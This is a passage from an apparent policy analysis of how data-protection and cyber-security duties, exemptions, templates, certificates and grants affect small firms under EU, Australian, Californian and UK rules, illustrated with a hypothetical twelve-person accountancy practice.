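The economic argument for a duty is strong in principle, but it is less clear how much the GDPR has raised security spending. The CNIL cites Eurostat figures on French firms with at least ten staff. The share that had updated their security rules in the previous year was 14.2% in 2015, 18.3% in 2019 and 12.1% in 2022. The CNIL takes these figures as a sign that the GDPR reduced underinvestment, but they fit a short burst of activity around 2018 just as well, since the 2022 share is lower than the 2015 share.

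### Regressive is not the same as disproportionate

There is fairly good evidence that the GDPR costs small firms more, relative to their size, than large ones. The evidence does not establish that the GDPR's duties are disproportionate. A duty is disproportionate only if it costs more than its protection is worth, or if a cheaper duty would protect people about as well, and hardly anyone has measured the benefits for small firms and their clients.

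How heavy the cost of compliance seems depends on whether it is divided by the number of employees or by the number of people whose data is protected. The practice's EUR 8,000 a year seems heavy at EUR 667 per employee, but if the practice holds data about 4,000 people, it spends only EUR 2 a year per person protected. A quarry with 200 workers that spent the same amount and held only its own payroll data would spend EUR 40 per employee and also EUR 40 per person protected, which is 20 times what the practice spends per person protected.

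A proper test of whether the duties are worth their cost would have to measure how much they reduce the chance of a breach. As a rough example, suppose a serious breach at the practice would cost 150 clients the CNIL survey's average of EUR 740 each, or EUR 111,000 in all, and cost the practice itself EUR 89,000 in repairs and lost fees, for a total of EUR 200,000. To justify EUR 8,000 a year by preventing such breaches alone, the duties would have to cut the yearly chance of one by four percentage points, for instance from 7% to 3%. Nobody knows whether they do. Multi-factor authentication and a tested backup might achieve most of that reduction, while a privacy notice would achieve none of it, although it serves people's right to know what a firm does with their data. The effect therefore probably differs from one duty to the next, which an average for the GDPR as a whole would hide.

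Small firms can have reason to complain of both high compliance costs and weak enforcement, although the CNIL argues in its concept paper that the two cannot be true of the same country at the same time. A conscientious practice may pay the full EUR 8,000 while a competitor ignores the law, pays nothing and never hears from the regulator. The costs then fall on the firms that least need supervision. Better enforcement would reduce that unfairness, but it would also raise total spending.

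The largest gap in the research is that none of these studies looks separately at small firms that use AI security tools, and their results do not transfer easily to those firms. Such a tool could lower the practice's overall costs by replacing manual checks, or raise them by adding duties and false alarms that take up staff time.

A useful study would follow firms with under 50 staff for several years, some with AI monitoring and some without. It would record the hours that staff and owners spend on compliance and on alerts, and count breaches in both groups. Researchers would also have to ask clients what they lost, because a firm's own books do not show that. Simply comparing buyers with non-buyers would not be enough. Firms that buy such tools probably already care more about security, and firms with good monitoring will report more breaches because they notice more of them.

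## Exempting small firms from duties

Exempting small firms from a duty is the most direct way to lower its cost for them. EU lawmakers have agreed to widen one such exemption, while Australia's government has accepted in principle that a much broader one should be removed.

### The argument from size

The case for exempting small firms is that compliance takes a larger share of their resources than of large firms' resources, and that they pose less risk to the people whose data they hold. If both claims are true, small firms should have lighter duties.

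The first premise is probably right, because the cost of keeping data rose about twice as much for the smallest firms in the cloud study as for the largest. The European Commission made the same point in its May 2025 explanatory memorandum to the Council of the EU, citing Mario Draghi's report, and applied it to firms that have recently outgrown the SME category.

A breach at a small firm usually does less total harm because the firm holds data about fewer people, but each of them can be hurt just as badly. Small firms are also numerous. A thousand clinics with 3,000 patients each hold as many patients' records as a hospital group with 3 million, and an exemption based on size would free all thousand clinics from the duties.

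A clinic with five staff holds its patients' diagnoses, prescriptions and mental health notes. A manufacturer with 600 staff makes machine parts for other companies and holds little personal data beyond its payroll and the names of a few hundred buyers. A thief with the clinic's files could blackmail patients individually, as happened in 2020 after a breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company. The manufacturer's payroll would also be worth stealing, but few of its employees would be harmed as badly.

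Exempting every firm with fewer than 250 staff would exempt the clinic but not the manufacturer, when it should do the opposite. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would exempt both and leave the clinic's patients no better protected.

The best argument for a size threshold is that it is easy to apply, because an owner can count staff without expert help. Its drawback is that a firm loses the exemption as soon as it passes the limit, which may lead a growing firm to put off hiring. Firms do outgrow the SME limit. About 20% of mid-sized companies just above it had been SMEs three years earlier, according to the Commission's memorandum.

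A law can also combine the two tests by exempting firms below a certain size unless their processing is risky. Article 30(5) of the GDPR does this, and its history shows that the wording of the exception matters a great deal.

### Why the existing exemption rarely applies

Article 30 requires a controller to keep a written record of how it uses personal data. For each use, the record gives the purpose, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, and any transfers outside the EU. Where possible, it also gives the retention period and a general description of the security measures. A processor keeps a shorter record of what it does for each client.

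Article 30(5) exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff, but the exemption is lost if the processing:

- is likely to put people at risk, even if the risk is not high
- is not occasional
- includes special categories of data or data about criminal convictions

Any one of these exceptions is enough to require a record. Almost every employer runs a payroll each month, which is not occasional, and payroll files often contain sick notes. A shop with three employees and a list of regular customers therefore needs a record of both. In a 2018 position paper, the data-protection authorities softened the rule slightly by saying that a small organisation has to record only the activities that fall under an exception. A firm could leave out a one-off prize draw, for example, but this saves little work.

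Many people nevertheless believe that small firms are exempt from much more. Armangau and Kroet (2025) wrote in the Euronews article *Commission to offer mid-cap companies data protection relief in simplification plan* that companies with fewer than 250 employees "are exempt from the data privacy rules". An owner who believed this might not provide a privacy notice or report a breach.

### From 250 staff to 1,000

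In May 2025, the Commission proposed replacing the three exceptions with one as part of Omnibus IV. A firm with fewer than 750 staff would have to keep records only of processing likely to result in a high risk. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes Article 30(5) as the package's main GDPR target. The Commission chose 750 because it wanted its new small mid-cap category to cover firms with up to three times the SME staff limit.

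In a joint opinion on 8 July 2025, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of reducing paperwork and noted that the change was limited and left the GDPR's other duties in place. But they asked why the Commission had chosen a threshold of 750 staff after mentioning 500 in an informal consultation that spring. They also wanted the law to make clear that public authorities could not use the exemption.

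Lawmakers then raised the threshold. Some governments in the Council of the EU asked for 1,000 staff and had secured it by 24 September 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States want to broaden definition of ‘small mid-caps’*. The governments seem to have been a little uneasy about the result, since the Council's *Draft Council Statement* (2025) describes the threshold as limited to Omnibus IV and "not a precedent for any future legislation". Three parliamentary committees backed the same figure but asked that support for SMEs not be diluted, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*.

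Negotiators reached a deal in June 2026. Besides the GDPR, it covers batteries, anti-dumping cases, refrigerant gases and the prospectuses companies publish when they sell shares, according to Paulic's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*.

Parliament approved the package in late November. The four bills each received between 572 and 627 votes, according to *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026), from the Czech news site První zprávy. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026), updated on 27 November, listed formal adoption by the Council as the remaining step.

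The Council does not appear to have taken that step by early December. *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026), the Council of the EU's summary of its ministers' meeting on 3 December, mentions debates on industrial policy, public procurement and better regulation, but not Omnibus IV. This is weak evidence, because ministers often adopt agreed texts without debate. Adoption is very likely, since the governments' ambassadors confirmed the compromise in June. The new rule will take effect 20 days after its publication in the EU's Official Journal, and the old one applies until then.

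### What the agreed text requires

Under the text in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), an organisation with fewer than 1,000 staff has to record only those activities that are likely to result in a high risk, in the sense used for impact assessments.

Under one further exception, a firm must always record any core business activity that obliges it to appoint a data protection officer. This covers large-scale monitoring of people and large-scale use of sensitive or criminal data. For instance, a laboratory with 30 staff that tests samples from 200,000 patients would need a record. A managed security provider that monitors the log-ins of thousands of its clients' employees probably would too.

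The new Article 30(5) sets its size limit by staff numbers alone. The small mid-cap category also has financial limits, which the agreed text raises to EUR 200 million in turnover or EUR 172 million in balance sheet total, but these do not affect the record-keeping exemption. A software company with 800 staff and a turnover of EUR 500 million could therefore use the exemption without being a small mid-cap. Within the GDPR, the category matters only for codes of conduct and certificates, whose authors must consider these firms' needs. The law firm Arthur Cox expects the change on codes to have little effect, because companies seldom use them.

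The manufacturer benefits most clearly, because it has too many staff for today's exemption but would probably need no record under the new text. According to a recital, sensitive data processed under employment law, such as sick notes, do not always create a high risk.

The clinic plainly needs a record today because it holds health data, but its position under the new text is less certain. It would need a record only if its processing is high-risk. It probably is, because the data are sensitive and patients are in a weak position, which are two of the nine signs that the authorities look for. But another recital of the GDPR says that a doctor working alone does not process patients' data on a large scale, and a clinic with two doctors might argue that it is hardly different. The new rule is better targeted than the old one on average, but it makes the duty less clear for small firms that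 hold sensitive data.

### The savings estimate

The European Commission (2025) estimated that Omnibus IV would save EUR 400 million a year and that there were nearly 38,000 small mid-caps. První zprávy reports that the Commission's current overview gives savings of EUR 380 million, and notes that this is still a forecast. Most of the savings are unrelated to data protection. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, attributes about EUR 66 million a year, roughly a sixth of the original total, to simpler GDPR records.

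EUR 66 million divided among 38,000 firms is about EUR 1,740 each, or 43 hours of work at EUR 40 an hour. That is plausible for a company with several hundred staff and dozens of systems. But if the total also includes savings by the EU's roughly 26 million SMEs, the saving is only about EUR 2.50 per firm. The European Outdoor Group links the saving to small mid-caps, so the higher figure is more likely.

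The count of firms is a poor measure of who benefits. It is based on the original limit of 750 staff, so the number under the final definition should be higher. It also applies financial limits that the record-keeping exemption does not have, and it leaves out the SMEs whose existing exemption will start to work.

Even at face value, the amount is only about 0.4% of the EUR 18.1 billion a year that Demirer and colleagues attribute to the GDPR, although the two estimates measure different kinds of cost. Record-keeping is easy to cut because nobody outside the firm normally sees the records, but for the same reason it was never likely to be the main expense.

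### Whether the accountancy practice would still need a record

The accountancy practice with 12 staff gets almost no benefit from the current exemption. The agreed text would relieve it of part of the work, but the duty would still apply to it because of its AI monitoring.

| What the practice does | Record needed now | Record needed under the agreed text |
|---|---|---|
| Pays its own staff | Yes | Probably not |
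| Keeps clients' tax files | Yes | Arguable |
| Runs payroll for 60 clients | Yes, as their processor | Arguable |
| Runs an ordinary spam filter | Yes | Probably not |
| Logs activity on staff laptops | Yes | Probably |
| Scores each employee's behaviour | Yes | Yes |

The scoring tool most clearly needs a record. It requires an impact assessment because it is likely to pose a high risk to employees, and the agreed text uses the same test for the record. The case for recording device monitoring without scores is less clear, but the practice should record it because it is systematic and concerns employees. An owner could reasonably decide either way about the tax and payroll files, which contain sensitive details about several thousand people.

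A firm that buys a monitoring tool to meet its security duty can therefore become subject to a record-keeping duty from which it would otherwise be exempt. This seems right, because a firm ought to be able to describe an activity like constant monitoring. The extra work is also slight, because the firm can copy most of the record entry from its impact assessment.

A more awkward flaw is that checking whether the exemption applies takes most of the work it would save. To know which of the firm's activities are high-risk, the owner has to list them all and consider what data each one uses, who sees the data and what could go wrong. That list already contains most of what the owner would have to put in a record.

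### Access requests and breaches without a record

The practice could legally answer an access request or report a breach without keeping a record, but it would still need most of the information that the record would contain.

| In the record | Where the practice needs it anyway |
|---|---|
| Purpose of each use | Privacy notice; answer to an access request |
| Kinds of people and data | Answer to an access request; breach notice |
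| Recipients, including suppliers | Privacy notice; answer to an access request |
| Transfers outside the EU | Privacy notice; answer to an access request |
| Retention periods | Privacy notice; answer to an access request |
| Security measures | Proof that security was adequate |

If a former employee asks for all the data the practice holds about them, the practice normally has a month to reply. Without a record, the owner has to remember that the payroll program, the email archive, the laptop logs and the security provider's servers may all contain some of it. The owner of a twelve-person firm can probably work this out in an afternoon, but the provider's logs are easy to forget, and a dismissed employee is likely to want those most.

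If ransomware locks a shared folder on a Friday evening, the practice has only days to work out whose data were in it and how sensitive they were. The person who knows may be on holiday, and the files that would show it may be encrypted. A two-page list of this information, printed or stored elsewhere, would then be well worth the time it took to write.

If the list took ten hours to write and four hours a year to update, at EUR 40 an hour, it would cost EUR 400 at first and EUR 160 a year afterwards. The yearly cost is about 2% of the EUR 8,000 that the practice was assumed to spend on compliance each year. These hours are a guess, but dropping the list would make sense only if they were several times too low. The practice should keep a short record of everything, whatever the law requires. The exemption lets it use its own format and protects it from a fine if an entry about the spam filter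 is missing.

### Australia exempts whole firms

Australia's Privacy Act generally does not apply to businesses with an annual turnover of AUD 3 million or less. By most estimates, this exempts more than nine in ten Australian businesses from nearly all of the Act's duties, including those on security, access and breach notification.

The exemption has many exceptions based on risk. A private clinic is covered whatever its turnover, because it provides a health service and holds health information. Businesses that trade in personal information or work under a contract with the federal government are also covered. Australian lawmakers evidently did not believe that small firms are always low-risk, and they made exceptions one industry at a time.

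An Australian version of the accountancy practice would have a turnover of about AUD 2 million, which is under the threshold. But it would hold its clients' tax file numbers, and firms of any size must follow separate rules on protecting those numbers and reporting their loss. Since July 2026, accountants and lawyers who provide certain services, such as setting up companies, have also had duties under anti-money-laundering law, and the Privacy Act applies to the related data. The practice would have to separate the files on its server that the Act covers from those it doesn't, and might find it simpler to comply for all of them.

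This method leaves odd gaps. A small law firm that does only criminal defence work would probably still be outside the Act, although its files could be as sensitive as those stolen from DPP Law in Merseyside.

The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended abolishing the exemption in 2008. A government review repeated the recommendation in February 2023, but said the government should first study the impact, develop support with small businesses and give them time to prepare. The government agreed in principle that September. Small-business groups objected to the cost. The amendments that parliament passed in late 2024 left the exemption in place, and the government put off removing it until a later round of reform. Small firms should check whether the exemption still applies with the regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, before relying on it.

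The 2024 amendments created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, and it also applies to small firms. It covers only intentional or reckless conduct, so an owner might be liable for secretly reading an employee's private messages but would not be for forgetting to install an update.

### California counts revenue and people

California's Consumer Privacy Act applies to a company that does business in the state for profit and meets at least one of three conditions:

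- its annual gross revenue exceeds USD 26.625 million
- it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year
- it earns at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information

The revenue figure has applied since January 2025. The state adjusts it for inflation every two years, so the next change is due in January 2027. "Sharing" here means passing data on for targeted advertising.

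The second and third conditions cover small companies that make money from data. An app developer with five staff that passes the details of 150,000 users to advertisers is covered, while a restaurant with five staff is not. These conditions measure risk better than headcount does, but they still miss a firm that holds very sensitive data about only a few people and never sells that data.

Other laws fill some of that gap. California requires businesses of any size to protect certain kinds of personal information with reasonable security and to tell people if it is stolen. Separate state and federal laws protect medical records. However, a small Californian firm usually has no duty under the Consumer Privacy Act to answer access requests.

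The table compares how each place's rules would treat three firms if they were based there. The manufacturer's annual turnover is assumed to be about EUR 120 million.

| | EU: duty to keep a record, under the agreed text | Australia: Privacy Act | California: Consumer Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy practice, 12 staff | For its staff monitoring, perhaps more | Mostly exempt | Exempt |
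| Clinic, 5 staff | Probably, for patients' files | Covered | Exempt, but health privacy laws apply |
| Manufacturer, 600 staff | Probably not | Covered | Covered |

The EU column covers only one duty, while the other two columns each cover a whole law. All three firms would still have to meet every other GDPR duty, such as securing their data and answering requests from the people whose data they hold.

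The Californian approach has some merit for the people whose data firms hold, because it keeps security and breach-notice duties for every firm and drops much of the rest for small ones. But an employee of the practice who suspected that a security tool was scoring their behaviour could not use the Act to find out, and a client could not use it to have old records deleted. Whether that matters depends on whether data-protection law is meant only to prevent harm or also to give people some control over what others know about them. The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, so it could hardly follow Australia's example and exempt small firms from the whole GDPR.

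### More exemptions or clearer rules

Many business groups want EU simplification to go much further than a shorter record. Svenskt Näringsliv's complaint that the Council is retreating on the Digital Omnibus is typical. SMEunited, which represents crafts and small businesses, is more worried about new laws. In a statement on a proposed consumer law, published in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it objects that overlapping requirements create legal uncertainty and compliance costs for small businesses, a problem that an exemption from one article of the GDPR does not address.

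AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warned that Omnibus IV would cause a "massive erosion of data protection". In May 2025, more than a hundred campaign groups, academics and others signed an open letter, coordinated by the digital-rights network EDRi, that opposed any reopening of the GDPR.

AK Europa's phrase is too strong for the change to Article 30(5), because people keep all their rights and firms keep their duties on security, transparency and breaches. The change still carries a real risk, since a firm that has never listed its data will probably answer requests less completely, and an authority that investigates it will have less to start from. With a limit of 1,000 staff, the exemption now includes companies that can easily afford to keep a record. It seems reasonable for firms of a dozen people but hard to justify for firms of 900.

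The open letter also expressed concern about what would follow, and six months later the Commission proposed far broader changes in the Digital Omnibus. noyb calls the member states' position on AI in that package "digital expropriation" in the title of its article *AI* (2026). That dispute is about which data companies may use to develop AI and has little to do with small firms' paperwork. The two packages are easy to confuse, partly because politicians present both as help for small businesses.

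Others have proposed replacing headcount with a better measure. In 2025 Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, proposed dividing the GDPR into layers, with the lightest rules for companies that hold data about fewer than 100,000 people and hold no sensitive data. The first condition is sensible and fairly easy to check. The second would cause the same problem as today's Article 30(5), because nearly every employer has a sick note on file. The accountancy practice, with data about some 4,000 people, would meet the first condition but fail the second because of its payslips.

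Clearer rules would probably help small firms more than further exemptions. Many of the German app developers surveyed in 2019 did not know the details of the law, and an exemption that depends on a legal test gives firms another detail to learn. The new small mid-cap category could add to the confusion because its limits differ between laws. A firm with 800 staff can qualify under Omnibus IV, but the pending proposal on NIS2 sets the limit at 750. The agreed text gives the Commission five years to report on the definition and list the versions in use.

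The Digital Omnibus may provide the most useful clarification, if its EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need an impact assessment become law. The new Article 30(5) refers to the same test of high risk, so those lists would also help firms decide what to record. For example, if behaviour scoring were listed as needing an assessment, an owner would know that it needs a record too.

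## Guidance, certificates and legal protection for small firms

The accountancy practice would have to describe how it scores its employees' behaviour even under the wider record-keeping exemption. Governments can keep a duty like this but make it cheaper to meet by offering guidance and templates, supporting certificates and codes of conduct, or paying for security tools and advisers. They can also limit a firm's liability after a breach if it followed a recognised standard, as Ohio and Texas do.

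### Templates for the GDPR

The EDPB promised in its Helsinki Statement of July 2025 to make GDPR compliance easier. It published plain-language summaries of five sets of guidelines that year, including those on breaches and access requests, according to its *Clarity in action* (2026).

The EDPB has also begun to write forms that firms only have to fill in. The first, in April 2026, was a voluntary template for impact assessments, with an explainer in simple language. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) says that after a public consultation every national authority will either adopt the template as its only standard or align its own template with it. A template for breach notices, with predefined options to choose from, followed on 10 June. Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Board adopts common template* reports that the EDPB expects small organisations without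 legal staff to save the most. The EDPB put both templates out for comment, so the final versions may differ.

The EDPB plans three more templates for 2026 and 2027: a record of processing, a privacy notice, and a form or flowchart for assessing legitimate interests. It chose them after a consultation that drew 82 replies. Although the consultation focused on SMEs, the EDPB (2026) counted only 16 replies from companies, and 32 from lawyers, data protection officers and professional associations. Respondents also wanted a template for contracts with processors. The EDPB did not include one in the three, but the European Commission's standard clauses already serve much of the same purpose.

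The impact assessment template would probably help the practice most, because it would list the questions to answer about the scoring tool. If the five templates together saved a quarter of the adviser's assumed fee of EUR 2,400 and ten hours of the owner's time, the practice would save EUR 1,200 a year, or 15% of its assumed compliance costs. That is only a guess, but templates are unlikely to save much more, because most of the work is finding the answers, which the owner would still have to do.

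### Advice from national regulators and cyber agencies

Some national regulators offered similar help before the EDPB did. France's CNIL provides free software for writing impact assessments, and Britain's ICO has an online generator for privacy notices.

In April 2026, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed that national authorities should stop issuing guidelines on matters the EDPB has already covered. This would spare firms conflicting advice, but national guidance can be shorter and closer to local employment law. The presidency also wanted the EDPB to write guidelines on the security measures that Article 32 of the GDPR requires. These could help the practice more than any template, because an owner without expertise will find it hard to judge what security is "appropriate". Either proposal could still fail in the negotiations with Parliament.

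Official advice on AI is growing, but much of it concerns chatbots or attackers' use of AI. ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026) reports joint advice from several national bodies on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The EDPB and the European Commission planned to publish joint guidelines in 2026 on how the AI Act fits with data-protection law. These could help the practice if they cover how both laws apply to a security tool that scores staff.

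Many firms seem to be adopting AI with little planning. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the British technology ministry DSIT, found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of those businesses had any practices for managing its security risks.

### Whether small firms use official guidance

In the same survey, 44% of businesses had looked for outside information on cyber security. The most common source was a consultant or IT provider, mentioned by 27% of businesses. Only 1% named the NCSC, the government's expert body. More may have read its advice without remembering who wrote it, or received it through their IT provider. Agencies might therefore reach more small firms by writing guidance for IT providers.

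The NCSC tested whether a different format would lead small firms to follow more of its advice. It gave 67 businesses with fewer than ten staff one of three versions of the advice and two weeks to act on it. Firms given the existing Small Business Guide completed 1.38 steps on average, and those given an article that divided the advice into small actions completed 1.48. The third group used an online toolkit that presented the same kind of actions as a checklist, with rewards for finishing them, and completed an average of 4.00 of about 17 steps. *Motivating small organisations to take action* acknowledges that the NCSC paid the participants and relied on their own reports of what they had done.

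A later trial, with unpaid users, drew about 2,500 visitors in five months. Those who completed at least one step completed an average of 7.9 out of about 30. This result is not directly comparable with the first trial's, because the average leaves out visitors who completed no steps, and many users were already interested in security. An adviser separately checked six small businesses and found that they had carried out 93% of their 133 completed steps correctly.

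The trials are small, but they suggest that rewriting advice in plainer language has little effect unless the firm also gets a checklist. The EDPB's templates may therefore help firms more than its summaries do. However, checklists work better for security settings than for legal judgements, such as whether monitoring staff is proportionate.

### Why small firms rarely use GDPR codes and certificates

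Article 40 of the GDPR lets an association write a **code of conduct** that applies the law to its sector. A supervisory authority approves the code, and an accredited body checks whether private-sector members follow it. A code for accountants could, for instance, set a normal retention period for security logs, so that each firm would not have to choose one alone. If an association with 5,000 members spent EUR 200,000 on the code, the cost would be EUR 40 per member, before any monitoring fees.

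Few sectors have such a code. *GDPR Certification*, a guide from Luxembourg's data-protection authority (CNPD), notes that the authority approved its first national code in 2024, six years after the GDPR began to apply. The code covers temporary employment agencies.

Article 42 of the GDPR provides for **certificates**, which an authority or an accredited body issues after an independent assessment. A certificate lasts up to three years, with checks during that period. The article, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 42 GDPR Certification*, requires authorities and lawmakers to take account of smaller firms' specific needs, but it does not set a price or a simpler procedure for them.

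A GDPR certificate covers particular processing operations, such as running a payroll. *Four GDPR certification myths dispelled*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says it is a common misunderstanding that products, systems and people can be certified. The practice therefore cannot make its staff monitoring compliant by buying a "GDPR-certified" tool. A certificate for the provider's hosting of logs would be useful evidence about the provider, but would not cover the practice's reasons for monitoring its employees.

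Firms also have few certificates to choose from. CNIL's January map, *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), lists thirteen schemes. One was still in preparation, and two others cover the skills of data protection officers and the quality of training courses, which left about ten for a firm's own processing. One of these, Europrivacy, is valid throughout the European Economic Area.

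The certifier sets the price, which depends on the firm's size and the complexity of its processing. The firm must also assemble evidence of its policies and measures before the assessment, and small firms often lack these documents. According to the IAPP, the firm then has obligations under its contract with the certifier that are separate from those under the GDPR. Most certificates probably require a record of processing, so a certified firm might have to keep one even where the wider exemption removed the legal duty to do so.

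A certificate gives a firm less legal certainty than it might expect. Medzini (2021), in *Governing the shadow of hierarchy*, explains that a certificate helps a firm demonstrate compliance but does not ensure it, and that an authority can demand more than the certificate covers. The CNPD says a certificate can reduce the severity of a sanction but not rule one out. A supplier with thousands of customers can spread the cost across them and use the certificate in its advertising. A practice with 900 clients has much less to gain, because those clients have probably never heard of Article 42.

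### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, is simpler and cheaper because it covers only basic security. It certifies the five controls that the ICO expects of every organisation holding personal data. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) describes these as firewalls that expose only necessary and secure services to the internet, secure settings with unneeded functions removed, accounts that give people only the access they need, protection against malicious software, and security updates.

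To get a Cyber Essentials certificate, a firm answers an online questionnaire, a senior person signs it, and an assessor checks the answers. The certificate lasts a year. Cyber Essentials Plus adds a technical audit of the same controls. East Midlands Growth Hub's *5 Cyber Essentials Every Business Needs in 2026* said that a change to the scheme in April 2026 would strengthen the requirements on log-ins and software updates and define more clearly which cloud services are covered.

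The table shows what a British firm with twelve staff might pay, before VAT. The figures come from ICAEW's *How do you become cyber certified?* (2025) and from the certification company Forensic Control (2026).

| Certificate | How somebody checks the firm | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Self-assessment that an assessor verifies | £440 a year |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | Technical audit | £1,600 a year at Forensic Control |
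| ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security | Outside audit | Upwards of about £6,000 |
| GDPR certificate | Outside assessment of particular processing | Set by the certifier |

These prices exclude staff time and any repairs the firm needs first. But the basic certificate includes cyber liability insurance for British organisations with a turnover below £20 million that certify their whole organisation.

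Take-up is still low among small firms. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of government data by the security company CyberSmart, counted 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, up by almost a fifth. The number of certificates in each size group was equal to 52% of large employers, 7.4% of firms with 10 to 49 staff, and 1.4% of smaller employers. The shares of employers with a certificate are probably lower, since one organisation can hold several and some belong to charities and public bodies. In DSIT's survey, 12% of firms with 10 to 49 staff said they had a certificate, but some respondents may have confused it with something else.

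About 85% of holders renewed in the latest quarter, so the scheme's main difficulty is attracting new firms. Only 17% of businesses in DSIT's survey had heard of it when the interviewer named it. In CyberSmart's figures, firms sought about 29% of certificates to meet an outside requirement, such as a contract or an insurer's demand, and another 40% to give customers confidence.

A certificate can also save a supplier work. In DSIT's 2024 evaluation, 76% of current and former holders said it reduced the checks customers made on them. The accountancy practice might be able to use a certificate in place of many answers in a water company's security questionnaire, though the company could still insist on its own form. Some clients require a certificate. Andrew Yearsley, chief technical officer at the accountancy firm Bishop Fleming, told ICAEW that some will not work with the firm unless it holds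 Cyber Essentials Plus.

### Whether Cyber Essentials prevents attacks

NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* states that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. In an earlier comparison, based on claims in 2022, certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same insurance policy.

These comparisons have a selection problem. A firm that applies for a certificate probably cares more about security than other firms, and may have better staff or a better IT provider, so it might have had fewer attacks anyway. The evaluation found signs of this, since holders thought it very likely that they would have adopted the controls without the scheme. But they may have been overconfident, because some said in interviews that certification had revealed gaps they had not known about.

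Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 uncertified firms make a claim each year, compared with 0.8 in every 1,000 certified firms, a difference of 92%. Some of that difference may arise because certified firms were already more careful. If they would have made 4 claims per 1,000 without the scheme, it reduced their claims by 80%. Their existing care would have to explain almost the whole difference for the scheme to be useless, which seems unlikely. But the number of claims avoided would fall from 9.2 to 3.2 per 1,000 firms. At £440 per certificate, firms would pay £137,500 in fees for each claim avoided instead of about £48,000, so a high percentage reduction does not establish that the certificate is good value.

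The evaluation could not settle this either. It surveyed 606 current and former holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate, but mostly asked about their confidence and habits. It did not try to measure the effect on successful attacks, because attacks are infrequent and firms may not disclose them. The evaluation cites a 2015 technical study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based weaknesses tested. The study is good evidence that the controls work when a firm applies them properly, but it does not show that certified firms apply them properly all year.

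A fairer test would be to invite more small firms to apply for free certification than the budget can cover, choose the recipients by lottery, and compare their losses with those of the other applicants over several years. All the applicants would have wanted a certificate, so interest in security could not explain any difference in losses.

When the evaluation came out, Joseph Jarnecki of the think tank RUSI told The Record that some of the results were promising but that take-up remained very low. The basic certificate is still worth getting for a small firm without a specialist, mainly because it is cheap and replaces a vague question about adequate security with five definite tasks. It does not deal with more advanced, targeted attacks, and it covers little about privacy notices, access requests or staff monitoring. The accountancy practice is in the EU, so it could look for a similar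 national scheme, such as Belgium's CyberFundamentals.

### Grants and shared advisers

Some small firms need help paying for security tools as well as certificates. Kit Digital, a Spanish programme with about EUR 3 billion of EU recovery money, gave SMEs and self-employed people vouchers for digital services. A firm with 10 to 49 staff could receive up to EUR 12,000 if it was up to date with its taxes and completed an online self-test. The firm chose from approved suppliers, who received the money directly.

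Firms could spend the voucher on cyber security, among other options, at up to EUR 125 per device for a year's service. The package had to include protection against malicious software and dangerous emails. A similar practice in Spain could have claimed EUR 1,500 for its twelve laptops, and that would probably have covered most of a basic package. But the voucher did not cover the owner's time, and after a year the firm had to pay the full price or drop the service.

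Spain awarded several hundred thousand of these vouchers, most of which could also go towards things like websites and invoicing software. The number of vouchers shows that small firms will accept help when the application is simple, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the programme prevented or how many firms would have bought the same services without it.

The EU's SECURE project also offers SMEs that make digital products up to EUR 30,000 to cover half the cost of preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act. This could help the 15-person company that sells an intrusion-detection tool, but not the practice, which only buys one. Applications first opened in early 2026, so it is too soon to judge the results.

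Britain has tried giving advice instead of money. In 2023, the NCSC began offering small charities and legal-aid firms about 20 hours of free expert help towards Cyber Essentials. This was well targeted, because they often hold very sensitive data and have little to spend. That could be enough time for an expert to find a forgotten administrator account like those at DPP Law and Levales. Most other small firms can get only a free 30-minute call with an approved adviser, a readiness tool and a preview of the certification questions (*Government urges businesses to adopt Cyber Essentials*, 2026). ICAEW has called for a national cyber resilience fund for SMEs. DSIT (2026) announced £90 million of new funding for cyber resilience in May, but small firms may not receive much of it.

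Firms can also share an adviser without a government programme. If a professional association hired one privacy and security specialist for EUR 90,000 a year and 100 small practices shared the cost, each would pay EUR 900 and get about 16 hours of the specialist's time. The specialist would repeatedly deal with the same three or four security tools, and could question each supplier once for all the practices. For the accountancy practice, this would probably be better value than the EUR 2,400 a year it is assumed to pay for a general adviser. The specialist would not answer alerts at night, which would remain the security provider's job.

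The economic case for public money is that a firm's security also benefits its clients and other outsiders. This is a stronger case for subsidising measures that reduce breaches, such as multi-factor authentication and tested backups, than for subsidising certificates. Grants should also be easy to claim. If the practice had to spend 30 hours applying for EUR 1,500, the owner's time at EUR 60 an hour would cost EUR 1,800, more than the grant.

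### How Ohio and Texas limit liability

Some US states give firms with good security legal protection after a breach, instead of funding security beforehand. Ohio's law took effect on 2 November 2018, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims*. The law gives businesses of any size a defence against tort claims (claims for wrongs such as negligence) alleging that poor security caused a data breach.

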